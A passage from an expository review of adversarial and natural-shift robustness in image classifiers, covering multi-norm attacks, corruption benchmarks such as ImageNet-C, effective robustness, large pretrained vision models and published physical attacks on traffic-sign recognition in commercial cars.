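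This comparison is more informative because nothing forces the 17 networks towards 50%. It still favours people somewhat, because the images came from a search for weaknesses in similar networks, and nobody has run an equivalent search for images that divide people. The 14-point gap applies to these unusual images and would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, where both people and networks make fewer errors. The gap does not contradict the networks' robust accuracy, which concerns only small changes to real photographs.

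### Evidence that adversarial training narrows the gap

Other experiments suggest that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. They then showed people the attacked images for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At an l2 bound of 30, attacks on an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but attacks on an adversarially trained one changed about 90% of them. When these attacks targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

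An attack on the robust network evidently has to change features that people also use, though the match is incomplete, since people needed about twice as large a change as the network did. The experiment also allowed larger changes than the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255, which limits the l2 length of a change to an image of this size to 6.1. It therefore does not show that a tenth of ImageNet labels also fail under the usual bound.

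Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal values nearly matched those for a real photograph. The network gave both images the same label, but when the match was at a late layer, people usually saw only noise. Of the changes they tried, adversarial training reduced this mismatch between people and networks the most, according to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), but no network eliminated it.

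These results are compatible with those of Reznik and colleagues, who tested only robust networks and so could not measure the effect of adversarial training. In earlier work they cite, when a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. Some adversarial training therefore seems to bring a network's classifications closer to people's than none does.

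Making a robust network more robust may not bring its judgments closer to people's. Among the 17 further networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy under attack and agreement with people, although all 17 came from near the top of the leaderboard and a weak link would be hard to detect in so few. Gaziv and colleagues varied the strength of training and found that attacks on a network trained at an l2 bound of 3 affected people more than attacks on one trained at a bound of 1, but raising the bound to 10 made the attacks less effective on people.

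## Attacks outside the norm bound used in training

RobustBench's main tables don't show how well a network classifies images with types of changes that were absent from its training, such as a slight rotation or light snowfall.

### Bounds that overlap without matching

On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the most the l-infinity bound allows, gives a total change with an l2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. That is more than three times the usual l2 bound of 0.5. Even a change picked at random within the l-infinity region has an l2 length of about 1. But an l2 attacker can change a single value by the full 0.5, about 16 times 8/255. Neither region contains the other, so a proof of robustness for one doesn't cover the other.

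The l1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, which favours attacks that concentrate on a few values. A typical l1 bound on CIFAR-10 is 2000/255, or about 7.8, which is enough to switch seven values from 0 to 1. A corner of the l-infinity region, where every value changes by the maximum allowed, has an l1 norm of 96.

### When resisting one attack invites another

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) showed that making a classifier more robust to one type of perturbation can make it less robust to another. It used an artificial task with two classes, one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature might be +1 or −1 and usually match the class, while each of 10,000 weak features might average +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

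A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any l-infinity change below 1, but an l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip that feature. If a classifier instead adds up the weak features, the total averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An l1 budget of 2 moves this total by only 2, but an l-infinity attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.04 can move it from +200 to −200. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. They proved a similar, slightly weaker result for l-infinity changes and rotations. Real photographs are more complicated, and the proof doesn't show that the same tradeoff applies to them.

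On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a wide ResNet trained against l-infinity changes of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an l-infinity and an l1 change for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an l-infinity change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels. Robustness transferred better from l1 to l-infinity than in the other direction, as a network trained only against l1 changes kept 53.4% accuracy under the l-infinity attack.

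Training on whichever attack was stronger for each image raised the two combined scores to 61.1% and 65.7%. Each is about five points below the accuracy of a network trained only on the harder attack of the pair. An attacker who split the budget between rotation and l-infinity changes on the same image lowered the second network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

On MNIST, adversarial training itself produced gradient masking in networks trained with PGD under three norms at once. The networks learned to ignore pixels below a threshold, which stops l-infinity attacks but also removes the gradient that gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks need. They appeared robust until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks without gradients, which reduced accuracy to about 50%.

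### Average and worst-case scores

With several attacks, one network has several robust accuracies, and there are three common ways to combine them:

average = mean of the accuracies under each attack

lowest = the smallest of those accuracies

union = share of images classified correctly under every allowed change of every kind

Union accuracy, like AutoAttack, counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. It is therefore never higher than the lowest accuracy under any one attack, which is never higher than the average. Calculating union accuracy requires image-by-image results, which many papers don't publish. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, it was close to the lowest accuracy.

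Singh and colleagues used AutoAttack with all three norms to test ImageNet networks that had been trained only against l-infinity changes of 4/255. The l1 bound of 75 lets an attacker switch 75 of an image's 150,528 values from 0 to 1. The averages below are calculated from their scores, and all figures are percentages.

| Network | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
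| ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues | 35.5 | 18.2 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 3.9 |
| ViT-S, Bai and colleagues | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 33.3 | 21.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 | 33.8 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 | 47.7 | 32.1 |

The ranking of the second and third rows depends on the score. ConvNeXt-T is 12 points ahead under l-infinity attacks and half a point ahead on average, but ViT-S is 7 points ahead on the lowest score. The average also depends on the bounds, and its definition gives no basis for choosing them. A smaller l1 bound would widen ConvNeXt-T's average lead if its l1 accuracy rises faster than ViT-S's as the bound shrinks.

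The first two rows compare the matched pair that seemed to suggest a convolutional network could be as robust as a transformer. Matching their training closed the gap under l-infinity attacks, the kind used in training, but the transformer is still 23 points ahead under l2 attacks and 18 points ahead under l1 attacks.

A small change to a convolutional network also helps, so attention isn't the whole explanation. Adding a convolutional stem to ConvNeXt-T raised its l-infinity score by only 0.9 points, but its l2 score by 10.4 and its l1 score by 9.6. Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem matters so much more for attacks the network wasn't trained against.

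### Nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths

The most systematic comparison on CIFAR-10 is by Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Besides the three norms, these included shifting colours, moving pixels slightly, stretching the image elastically, altering its JPEG encoding and making changes of limited LPIPS size. To put easy and hard attacks on one scale, they divided each accuracy by that of a specialist:

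score = 100 × (network's accuracy) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack)

A network scores 50 if its accuracy against an attack is 30% and the specialist's is 60%. The highest average score across all 180 settings was 67.76, achieved by a network trained against three norms with extra data. The highest worst-case score, meaning a network's lowest score in any setting, was only 3.30.

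Dai and colleagues conclude that every network did worse than random guessing in the worst case. This follows from the 3.30, even though that figure is a ratio. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so even the best of the 16 networks had less than 3.3% accuracy in its worst setting, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The standard is harsh, though, because one very strong setting out of 180 is enough to produce a low score, which is little evidence of how the network did in the other 179.

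The two leaderboards also rank the networks differently. The three networks with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on average score and had the lowest clean accuracy of all 16, at about 72%. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist. The best score against elastic stretching, 38.48, came from a network trained only against l-infinity attacks.

Some trends from RobustBench disappear here. Among ResNets trained against LPIPS changes, smaller ones generally scored higher than larger ones. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score but hardly affected the worst case. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because it made the networks less robust to elastic stretching.

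### What Auto-ART measured

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines a review of earlier papers with a new testing program. It takes the clean and l-infinity accuracies of its ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and the finding about random guessing from Dai and colleagues. For the new results on this question, Talluri attacked the ten networks under several norms. Their average accuracy across norms was 12.3 points below their l-infinity score, and their lowest was 23.5 points below it. Every network whose results Talluri breaks down by norm was weakest against l1 attacks.

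The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but that gap is 11.2 points. The program is also meant to cover spatial and semantic changes, but the listed attacks cover only the three norms. Talluri lists several attack strengths for each norm, with l-infinity bounds up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual bound. It doesn't specify which strengths the averages include.

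The size of the drop is therefore hard to interpret, though its direction agrees with the earlier studies. In Talluri's example, a WideResNet-70-16 with 70.69% l-infinity accuracy passes a 40% threshold until the wider test shows that it is weak. However, subtracting 23.5 points would leave 47.2%, which still passes. The only l1 attack listed is EAD, an older method, and a stronger attack might lower that figure.

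### Snow, wood grain and warped images

A small rotation changes a great many pixel values, and a sticker changes a few of them completely, so neither fits within a small l-infinity bound. ImageNet-UA is a benchmark for such changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built the first version, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded it in a 2023 revision with the same title. Each attack is a program A that distorts an image x according to a list of settings δ:

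x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In these attacks, the norm bound applies to the distortion's settings, δ, instead of the pixels. In the snow attack, δ controls the brightness of individual flakes. In the wood attack, it controls a pattern of concentric rings drawn over the image, and in the elastic attack, it controls how far each part of the image moves. PGD then searches for the most damaging settings, which distinguishes the benchmark from tests that apply random distortions. In one comparison, accuracy was 74.1% after a random search of 1,000 settings per image and 7.2% after a search with gradients.

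The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight such attacks. To check that the attacked images were still recognisable, Kaufmann and colleagues had four people label each image. The majority answer was correct for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. The glitch attack, which greys the image and shifts its colours in horizontal bars, was an exception, reducing human accuracy to 80.2%.

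In the 2019 version, training against l-infinity attacks improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks, but less so at a large bound. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 14.0 on six unfamiliar attacks, on a scale that again compares each network with specialists. Training at a bound of 4/255 raised this to 42.3. Increasing the bound to 32/255 raised the network's l-infinity score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered its score on unfamiliar attacks to 31.8. Training against l2 changes worked better, with a best score of 50.7 on the unfamiliar attacks. L2 training was also better for a ResNet-50 in the 2023 version, with a UA2 of 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for l-infinity training and 1.6% without adversarial training.

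The results for individual attacks show where l-infinity training helps. The table compares a ConvNeXt adversarially trained at 4/255 with a larger ConvNeXt-V2 trained on more images but without adversarial training.

| Attack | ConvNeXt-B, l-infinity training | ConvNeXt-V2-L, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 4/255 (not in UA2) | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Snow | 30.2% | 4.0% |
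| Wood | 47.9% | 34.4% |
| Elastic | 23.8% | 39.1% |
| Gabor (striped noise) | 12.8% | 23.1% |
| Glitch | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Pixel (blocky image) | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured shapes) | 2.5% | 16.1% |
| UA2, average of the eight | 22.3% | 19.2% |

The adversarially trained network performs better on average, but the ordinary network performs better on five of the eight attacks. Some of the ordinary network's advantage on those five is probably due to its size and data, which also give it higher clean accuracy (87.3% compared with 76.1%).

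DINOv2, a large transformer trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest UA2 score, 27.7%, but its lead is doubtful. Its accuracy under l-infinity PGD also appeared to be 15.3% at 4/255, and it changed little with the bound, from 16.7% at 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255. Two of AutoAttack's attacks then reduced it to 0.0% at all three bounds. The eight UA2 attacks use the same kind of PGD search, so they may also overestimate DINOv2's robustness. An adversarially trained ViT-B has the second-highest score among the published baselines, only 1.9 points lower.

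Several methods improved on plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-28-10 trained at 8/255 had a UA2 of 39.8%, and one trained with learned noise to resist attacks in three norms had 51.1%. But a network trained with l-infinity attacks at 4/255 and 50 million synthetic images reached 51.5%, so more data helped as much against unfamiliar attacks as the learned noise did.

### Is the narrow test a necessary first step?

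Defenders of the usual benchmark can reply that a broad test means little until a network has passed a narrow, exact one. A broad benchmark is also harder to run as carefully as Croce and colleagues run theirs. Dai and colleagues left out half of AutoAttack to save time and used only CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would require too much computation. The DINOv2 result shows that a weaker attack can miss vulnerabilities.

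A classifier needs l-infinity robustness to withstand an attacker who can choose any kind of change. If its l-infinity accuracy is 0%, its union score, the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack, is also 0%, however well it handles other attacks such as simulated snow. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that norm robustness isn't necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks, but they base this on an average over eight attacks that exclude l-infinity ones. ConvNeXt-V2-L has a respectable average on those eight despite having no protection against l-infinity attacks.

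The reply is a weaker defence of ranking networks by l-infinity score alone. Kaufmann and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks with higher norm robustness tended to have higher UA2 scores, so a rise from 0% to 50% probably indicates some robustness beyond the bound, but small differences near the top may not. ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 1.5 points under l-infinity attacks but trails it by 7 under l2 and 9 under l1. Much of the missing information takes little extra work to collect. Singh and colleagues got it by running AutoAttack twice more on the same 5,000 images, and those two runs distinguished a ResNet-50 from a ViT-S that the standard test had placed one point apart.

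## Natural changes in images: corruptions, new photographs and new test sets

The snow attack in ImageNet-UA searches for the snowflakes that most harm a particular network's performance. Real snow does not depend on the network, so the relevant measure is the network's average error rate in snow.

Researchers study three kinds of change that involve no attacker. The first is synthetic corruption, in which a program adds noise, blur or fog to existing test photographs. The second is a new test set, made up of new photographs of the same classes collected in much the same way as the old ones. The third is a change in how familiar classes appear, with unusual forms, settings or viewpoints, such as a chair lying on its side or a painting of a goldfinch. All three are distribution shifts, which are differences between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Corruption is the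 easiest to study because the program changes only one thing. New photographs can differ from the old ones in many ways at once, and nobody can set a norm bound on the difference.

### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set. The benchmark is meant for networks that were not trained on these corruptions.

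Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the benchmark divides each network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. If E(f, s, c) is the share of images that network f misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

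If a network misclassifies 35%, 45%, 60%, 70% and 80% of foggy images at the five severities, and AlexNet misclassifies 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, the network's corruption error for fog is the ratio of the sums, 290/375, or 77%. ResNet-50's corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, and its mCE is 76.7%.

A network that does better on clean images usually does better on corrupted ones too, so a low mCE may be weak evidence of robustness itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative version, which first subtracts the clean error from the error at each severity. Suppose the newer network has a clean error of 24% and AlexNet 44%, close to the real rates for ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Summed over the five severities, fog then adds 290 − 5 × 24 = 170 points of error to the newer network and 375 − 5 × 44 = 155 to AlexNet, for a relative error of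 110%. The newer network still makes fewer mistakes in fog, but its error rises more from its clean level. Similarly, the real ResNet-50 had an mCE almost a quarter lower than AlexNet's, but its relative score was about the same or, if anything, slightly worse.

### Fog that thickens with distance

ImageNet-C's fog covers near and far objects alike. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used the distance from the camera to each point in the scene to make corruptions more realistic. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

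foggy pixel = clean pixel × t + fog colour × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

In simulated fog, the fraction of an object's light that reaches the camera is e^(−βd), where d is the object's distance and β is how dense the fog is. With β = 0.03 per metre, 74% of the light from a dog 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 22% from a house 50 metres away. A program can use the same distances to blur only the background, or to simulate camera movement by smearing near objects more than far ones.

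ImageNet has no distance measurements, so Kar and colleagues used another network to estimate them when creating ImageNet-3DCC. In a check on indoor scenes with known distances, a model's errors on images corrupted using estimated distances correlated well (0.79) with its errors on images corrupted using the true ones. The model predicted the orientation of surfaces, so the check is only indirect evidence for classification.

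Rankings on ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-C are broadly similar, with a few differences. On ImageNet-C, ANT, which trains on learned noise, beats AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, but the two are about equal on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding a second augmentation method to AugMix also helped much less on ImageNet-3DCC than on ImageNet-C. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C may therefore be specific to its 15 corruptions. Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC scores to their leaderboard partly to detect such overfitting, though they still sort the entries by ImageNet-C score.

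### Two leaderboards with different leaders

For CIFAR-10, RobustBench's corruption track reports plain accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of ImageNet-C. Two entries share first place at 92.78%. One is an ensemble of small WideResNet-18-2 networks, each with 95% of its weights removed, and the other is a WideResNet-28-4 trained on blended and noisy images. Neither appears on the attack track, whose leader, WideResNet-94-16, has no corruption score. Several adversarially trained networks appear on both tracks.

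| Network | Clean | Attacked, 8/255 | Corrupted | Lost to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 73.46% | 21.3 points |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020, no extra images | 85.29% | 57.14% | 76.37% | 8.9 points |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2022, trained for larger bounds | 85.32% | 58.04% | 76.78% | 8.5 points |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2022, stronger augmentation | 88.71% | 57.81% | 80.12% | 8.6 points |
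| WideResNet-70-16, 2020, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% | 81.84% | 9.3 points |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021, extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% | 82.82% | 9.4 points |
| Ensemble of pruned networks | 96.56% | not listed | 92.78% | 3.8 points |

Adversarial training more than halved the accuracy lost to corruption. The five adversarially trained networks all lost about nine percentage points, even though their accuracy under attack ranged from 57% to 67%. Those that did better on corrupted images were the ones that did better on clean images. Training against l2 attacks worked better for corrupted images, on which the l2 version of the 2021 WideResNet-70-16 scored 88.23%.

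The average also hides how poorly adversarially trained networks handle fog. On 1,000 images with the thickest fog, Croce and colleagues found 74.4% accuracy for the ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. This is probably because attacks mostly disturb fine detail, so adversarial training makes a network depend more on coarse patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

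On ImageNet, adversarial training doesn't improve even average accuracy on corrupted images. An adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 scores 36.09% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarially trained model loses fewer points to corruption, but its accuracy on clean images is eight points lower. The leading model on ImageNet-C, with 67.55%, is a DeiT-B transformer trained to handle corruptions rather than attacks.

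### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether any of this carries over to real photographs. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data.

Seven of the conditions used unmodified images. ImageNetV2 was built by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's test set. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A collects web photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The other four conditions come from two sets of video clips. In two of them, the model classifies one frame from each clip, and in the other two it is scored on its worst answer among neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to a person. This score is close to robust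 accuracy, but the changes come from the video rather than an attacker.

More accurate networks tend to do better on any new test set, so Taori and colleagues first fitted a curve β to the ordinary networks. It predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. They then defined two quantities:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the old set)

relative robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy of the original network on the new set

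Relative robustness applies when someone has modified a network or its training and wants to know if the change helped. Suppose an ordinary network scores 90% on the old test and 76% on the new one, as the curve predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. After adversarial training, it scores 80% on the old test and 75% on the new one. If the curve predicts 66% on the new test for that old-test score, the effective robustness is 75 − 66 = +9 points. The relative robustness is 75 − 76 = −1 point. The modified network does far better on the new test than other networks with the same accuracy on the old one, but the original network still classifies the new photographs slightly more accurately. A useful method should make both numbers positive.

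### What carried over to real photographs

For ordinary networks, accuracy on the original ImageNet test explained practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Every ordinary network did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, whereas people classify the two sets about equally well. When a different architecture changed accuracy on the original test, accuracy on the new tests almost always changed by about as much as this relationship predicted.

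Adversarially trained networks did score above the curve on the video tests. Their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points on one set and +4.9 on the other, so training against tiny artificial changes also made them steadier under tiny natural ones. But their relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 networks, averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. The loss of clean accuracy was larger than the gain in steadiness, so an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more of the worst frames correctly.

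The one notable success was on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where a network trained with PGD and an added denoising component had an effective robustness of +22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7. Renditions change texture much more than shape, which may suit a network that has learned to ignore fine detail.

Robustness to synthetic changes seldom carried over to newly collected photographs. Among the models not trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. These correlations are low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied little, with nearly all the models within about two points of the curve. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a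 better predictor than the average over all corruptions, but training on those corruptions did not produce much effective robustness.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about corruptions, finding that performance on synthetic blur was correlated with performance on real blurry photographs. The results are compatible, because artificial blur is a reasonable stand-in for real blur but a poor one for whatever makes ImageNetV2 harder than ImageNet.

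More training data helped, though not reliably. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Of two networks trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2. In the best case, extra data reduced the accuracy lost between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues concluded that data on this scale was still far from closing the gap.

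### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Much larger models have since scored far higher on some of these tests, but the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has barely changed. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a Meta model with seven billion weights, trained on unlabelled images. With a simple linear classifier on top, it scores 79.0% on ObjectNet and 86.9% on ImageNet-A, where the small transformer in the matched comparison of 2021 scored 12.2%. It scores 88.4% on ImageNet and 81.4% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 7.0 points. For SigLIP 2, a Google model trained on captioned images, the drop is 7.5 points, the same as for the best case in 2020.

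DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 score nearly the same on most of these test sets, but DINOv3 does better on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, it scores 19.6 and SigLIP 2 scores 30.0.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress is robustness and how much is familiarity with similar images. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million pairs, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). Collections of that size include blurry, noisy and badly compressed pictures, as well as paintings and sketches. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found counterparts to ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train many models. Because a model trained on LAION has already seen fog and blur, ImageNet-C doesn't test how well it handles unfamiliar corruptions.

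Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The new images' distance from LAION, measured by FID, was about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C's images. They tested 58 vision models and two chatbots that accept images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 16 broad classes. Among nine models trained on LAION, scores varied much more on the new distortions, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older tests of this kind.

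They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. The best models matched or beat the best of these people. This reverses the usual finding for distorted images, and familiar distortions can't explain it. The models may still have had other advantages, since many had trained on ImageNet's classes and the people had little time to look.

Good results on natural images do not show that a model can withstand attacks. The accuracy of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, fell to zero under two of AutoAttack's attacks. Protection against attacks does not improve results on natural images either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a version of CLIP made robust to attacks scored only 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all of the paper's tests.

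A model that is accurate on clean images can still fail on noisy ones. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared three models trained on captioned images, CLIP, the original SigLIP and ALIGN, in six practical settings. ALIGN recognised people in clean images most accurately, but a little noise brought it close to random guessing, while CLIP and SigLIP stayed accurate.

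Synthetic corruptions may be more useful for predicting which images a classifier will fail on than for ranking models. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had photographed again from a screen and from paper prints. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the pictures by the classifier's average confidence in the correct class under 18 synthetic corruptions. The 20% of pictures with the lowest confidence accounted for 67% of the failures in mild screen photographs and 45% of those in mild print photographs. Ranking by confidence on the clean picture gave 58% and 36%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the corruptions. Photographing a screen adds blur and changes the lighting, much as the synthetic corruptions do, so the method might be worse at predicting failures on objects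 seen from strange angles.

### The chance of error under random changes

Corruption tests average over a few fixed effects. Probabilistic robustness applies the same idea inside a norm bound, by asking how likely a random change is to cause an error:

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ of size at most γ

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured probabilistic robustness (PR) for 229 models with ten architectures on seven datasets. They drew 100 random changes for each test image and reported both the average PR across images and the share of images with a PR of at least a chosen level, such as 99%. Both scores count only images that the network classifies correctly when clean.

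The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show that average performance is a poor guide to worst-case performance. The random changes are uniform noise, and a bound of 0.03 is about 8/255.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Average PR, 0.03 | Average PR, 0.12 | Images with PR of 99% or more, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 89.82% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 94.90% |
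| Adversarial, PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 98.01% |
| Adversarial, TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 98.22% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 98.24% |

AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs several PGD attacks on each training image and trains on the resulting image that is surrounded by the largest region of misclassified inputs. This takes about five times as long as PGD training.

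The two kinds of ranking broadly agree, since adversarial training beats ordinary training and noise training on both. Zhang and colleagues say that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest there may be little practical need for methods aimed at it alone. The converse doesn't hold, because noise training improved the average but left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero. Among the methods that use attacks, the order can reverse. AT-PR has the best average in the table, by a tiny margin, but the lowest non-zero score under AutoAttack.

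The claim that adversarial training works better on average also depends on leaving out images that the network misclassifies before any noise is added. If those count as errors, the ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 92.6% of images correctly (94.85% × 97.64%) under noise of up to 0.03, compared with about 83.5% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.12, the ordinary network classifies about 45% correctly and the PGD-trained one about 80%. Someone who expects only faint noise and no attacker would do better with the ordinary network.

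The same network can have an average error of 2% and a worst-case error of 100% because a random change almost never points in a harmful direction. In the simple linear classifier described earlier, an attacker who moves each of the 3,072 values by 8/255 can change the label of a picture that scores +0.5 for "cat" to "dog". If coin flips decide whether each value goes up or down, the score would have to move about 29 times as far as usual to change the label, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^180.

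This picture is as safe as any picture could be under the probabilistic measure, but it counts as an error under the adversarial one. Of the 2^3,072 (about 10^925) ways to choose the directions, more than 10^700 make the classifier label the cat a dog. Random sampling would never find one of these, but an attacker with the gradient can find one in a single step.

Real networks can show the same split. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that stronger attacks had already defeated. They made short sequences in which each photograph slowly tilted, brightened or slid across the frame, and counted how often a network changed its answer during each sequence. Networks with the defence changed their answers substantially less often.

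## Attacks on deployed image classifiers

Benchmark attackers have the network's gradients and edit the digital image directly. People who attack commercial products seldom have the gradients, and someone trying to fool a car's camera can change only the scene in front of it. The change also has to keep working as the car approaches and the light shifts. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks therefore usually need much larger changes than digital ones. However, physical attackers don't have to stay within the benchmark limit of 8/255 per pixel, and can cover half a sign with stickers or remove it.

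### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes the best-known early experiment, an attack on a real stop sign using black and white stickers. The stickers made the target network give the attackers' chosen wrong label in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), that label was a speed limit sign.

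The network was a classifier, which only names a sign, but a car needs a detector, which must also find the sign in a street scene. Other researchers soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Attacks designed for detectors followed, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

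### Thirty tests on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

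Wang and colleagues chose RP2, SIB and FTE, three attacks that hide a sign from a detector. All three had already fooled detectors other than the ones used to design them. For each attack, they computed patterns on two public detectors, printed them and drove each car past the altered sign three times. They drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, in sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

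One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and Car 2 recognised both. With six attack patterns for each of these five sign-recognition functions, there are 30 combinations.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar detectors, original paper | Car 2, stop sign | The other four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 2 patterns worked | 0 of 8 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 2 patterns worked | 0 of 8 |
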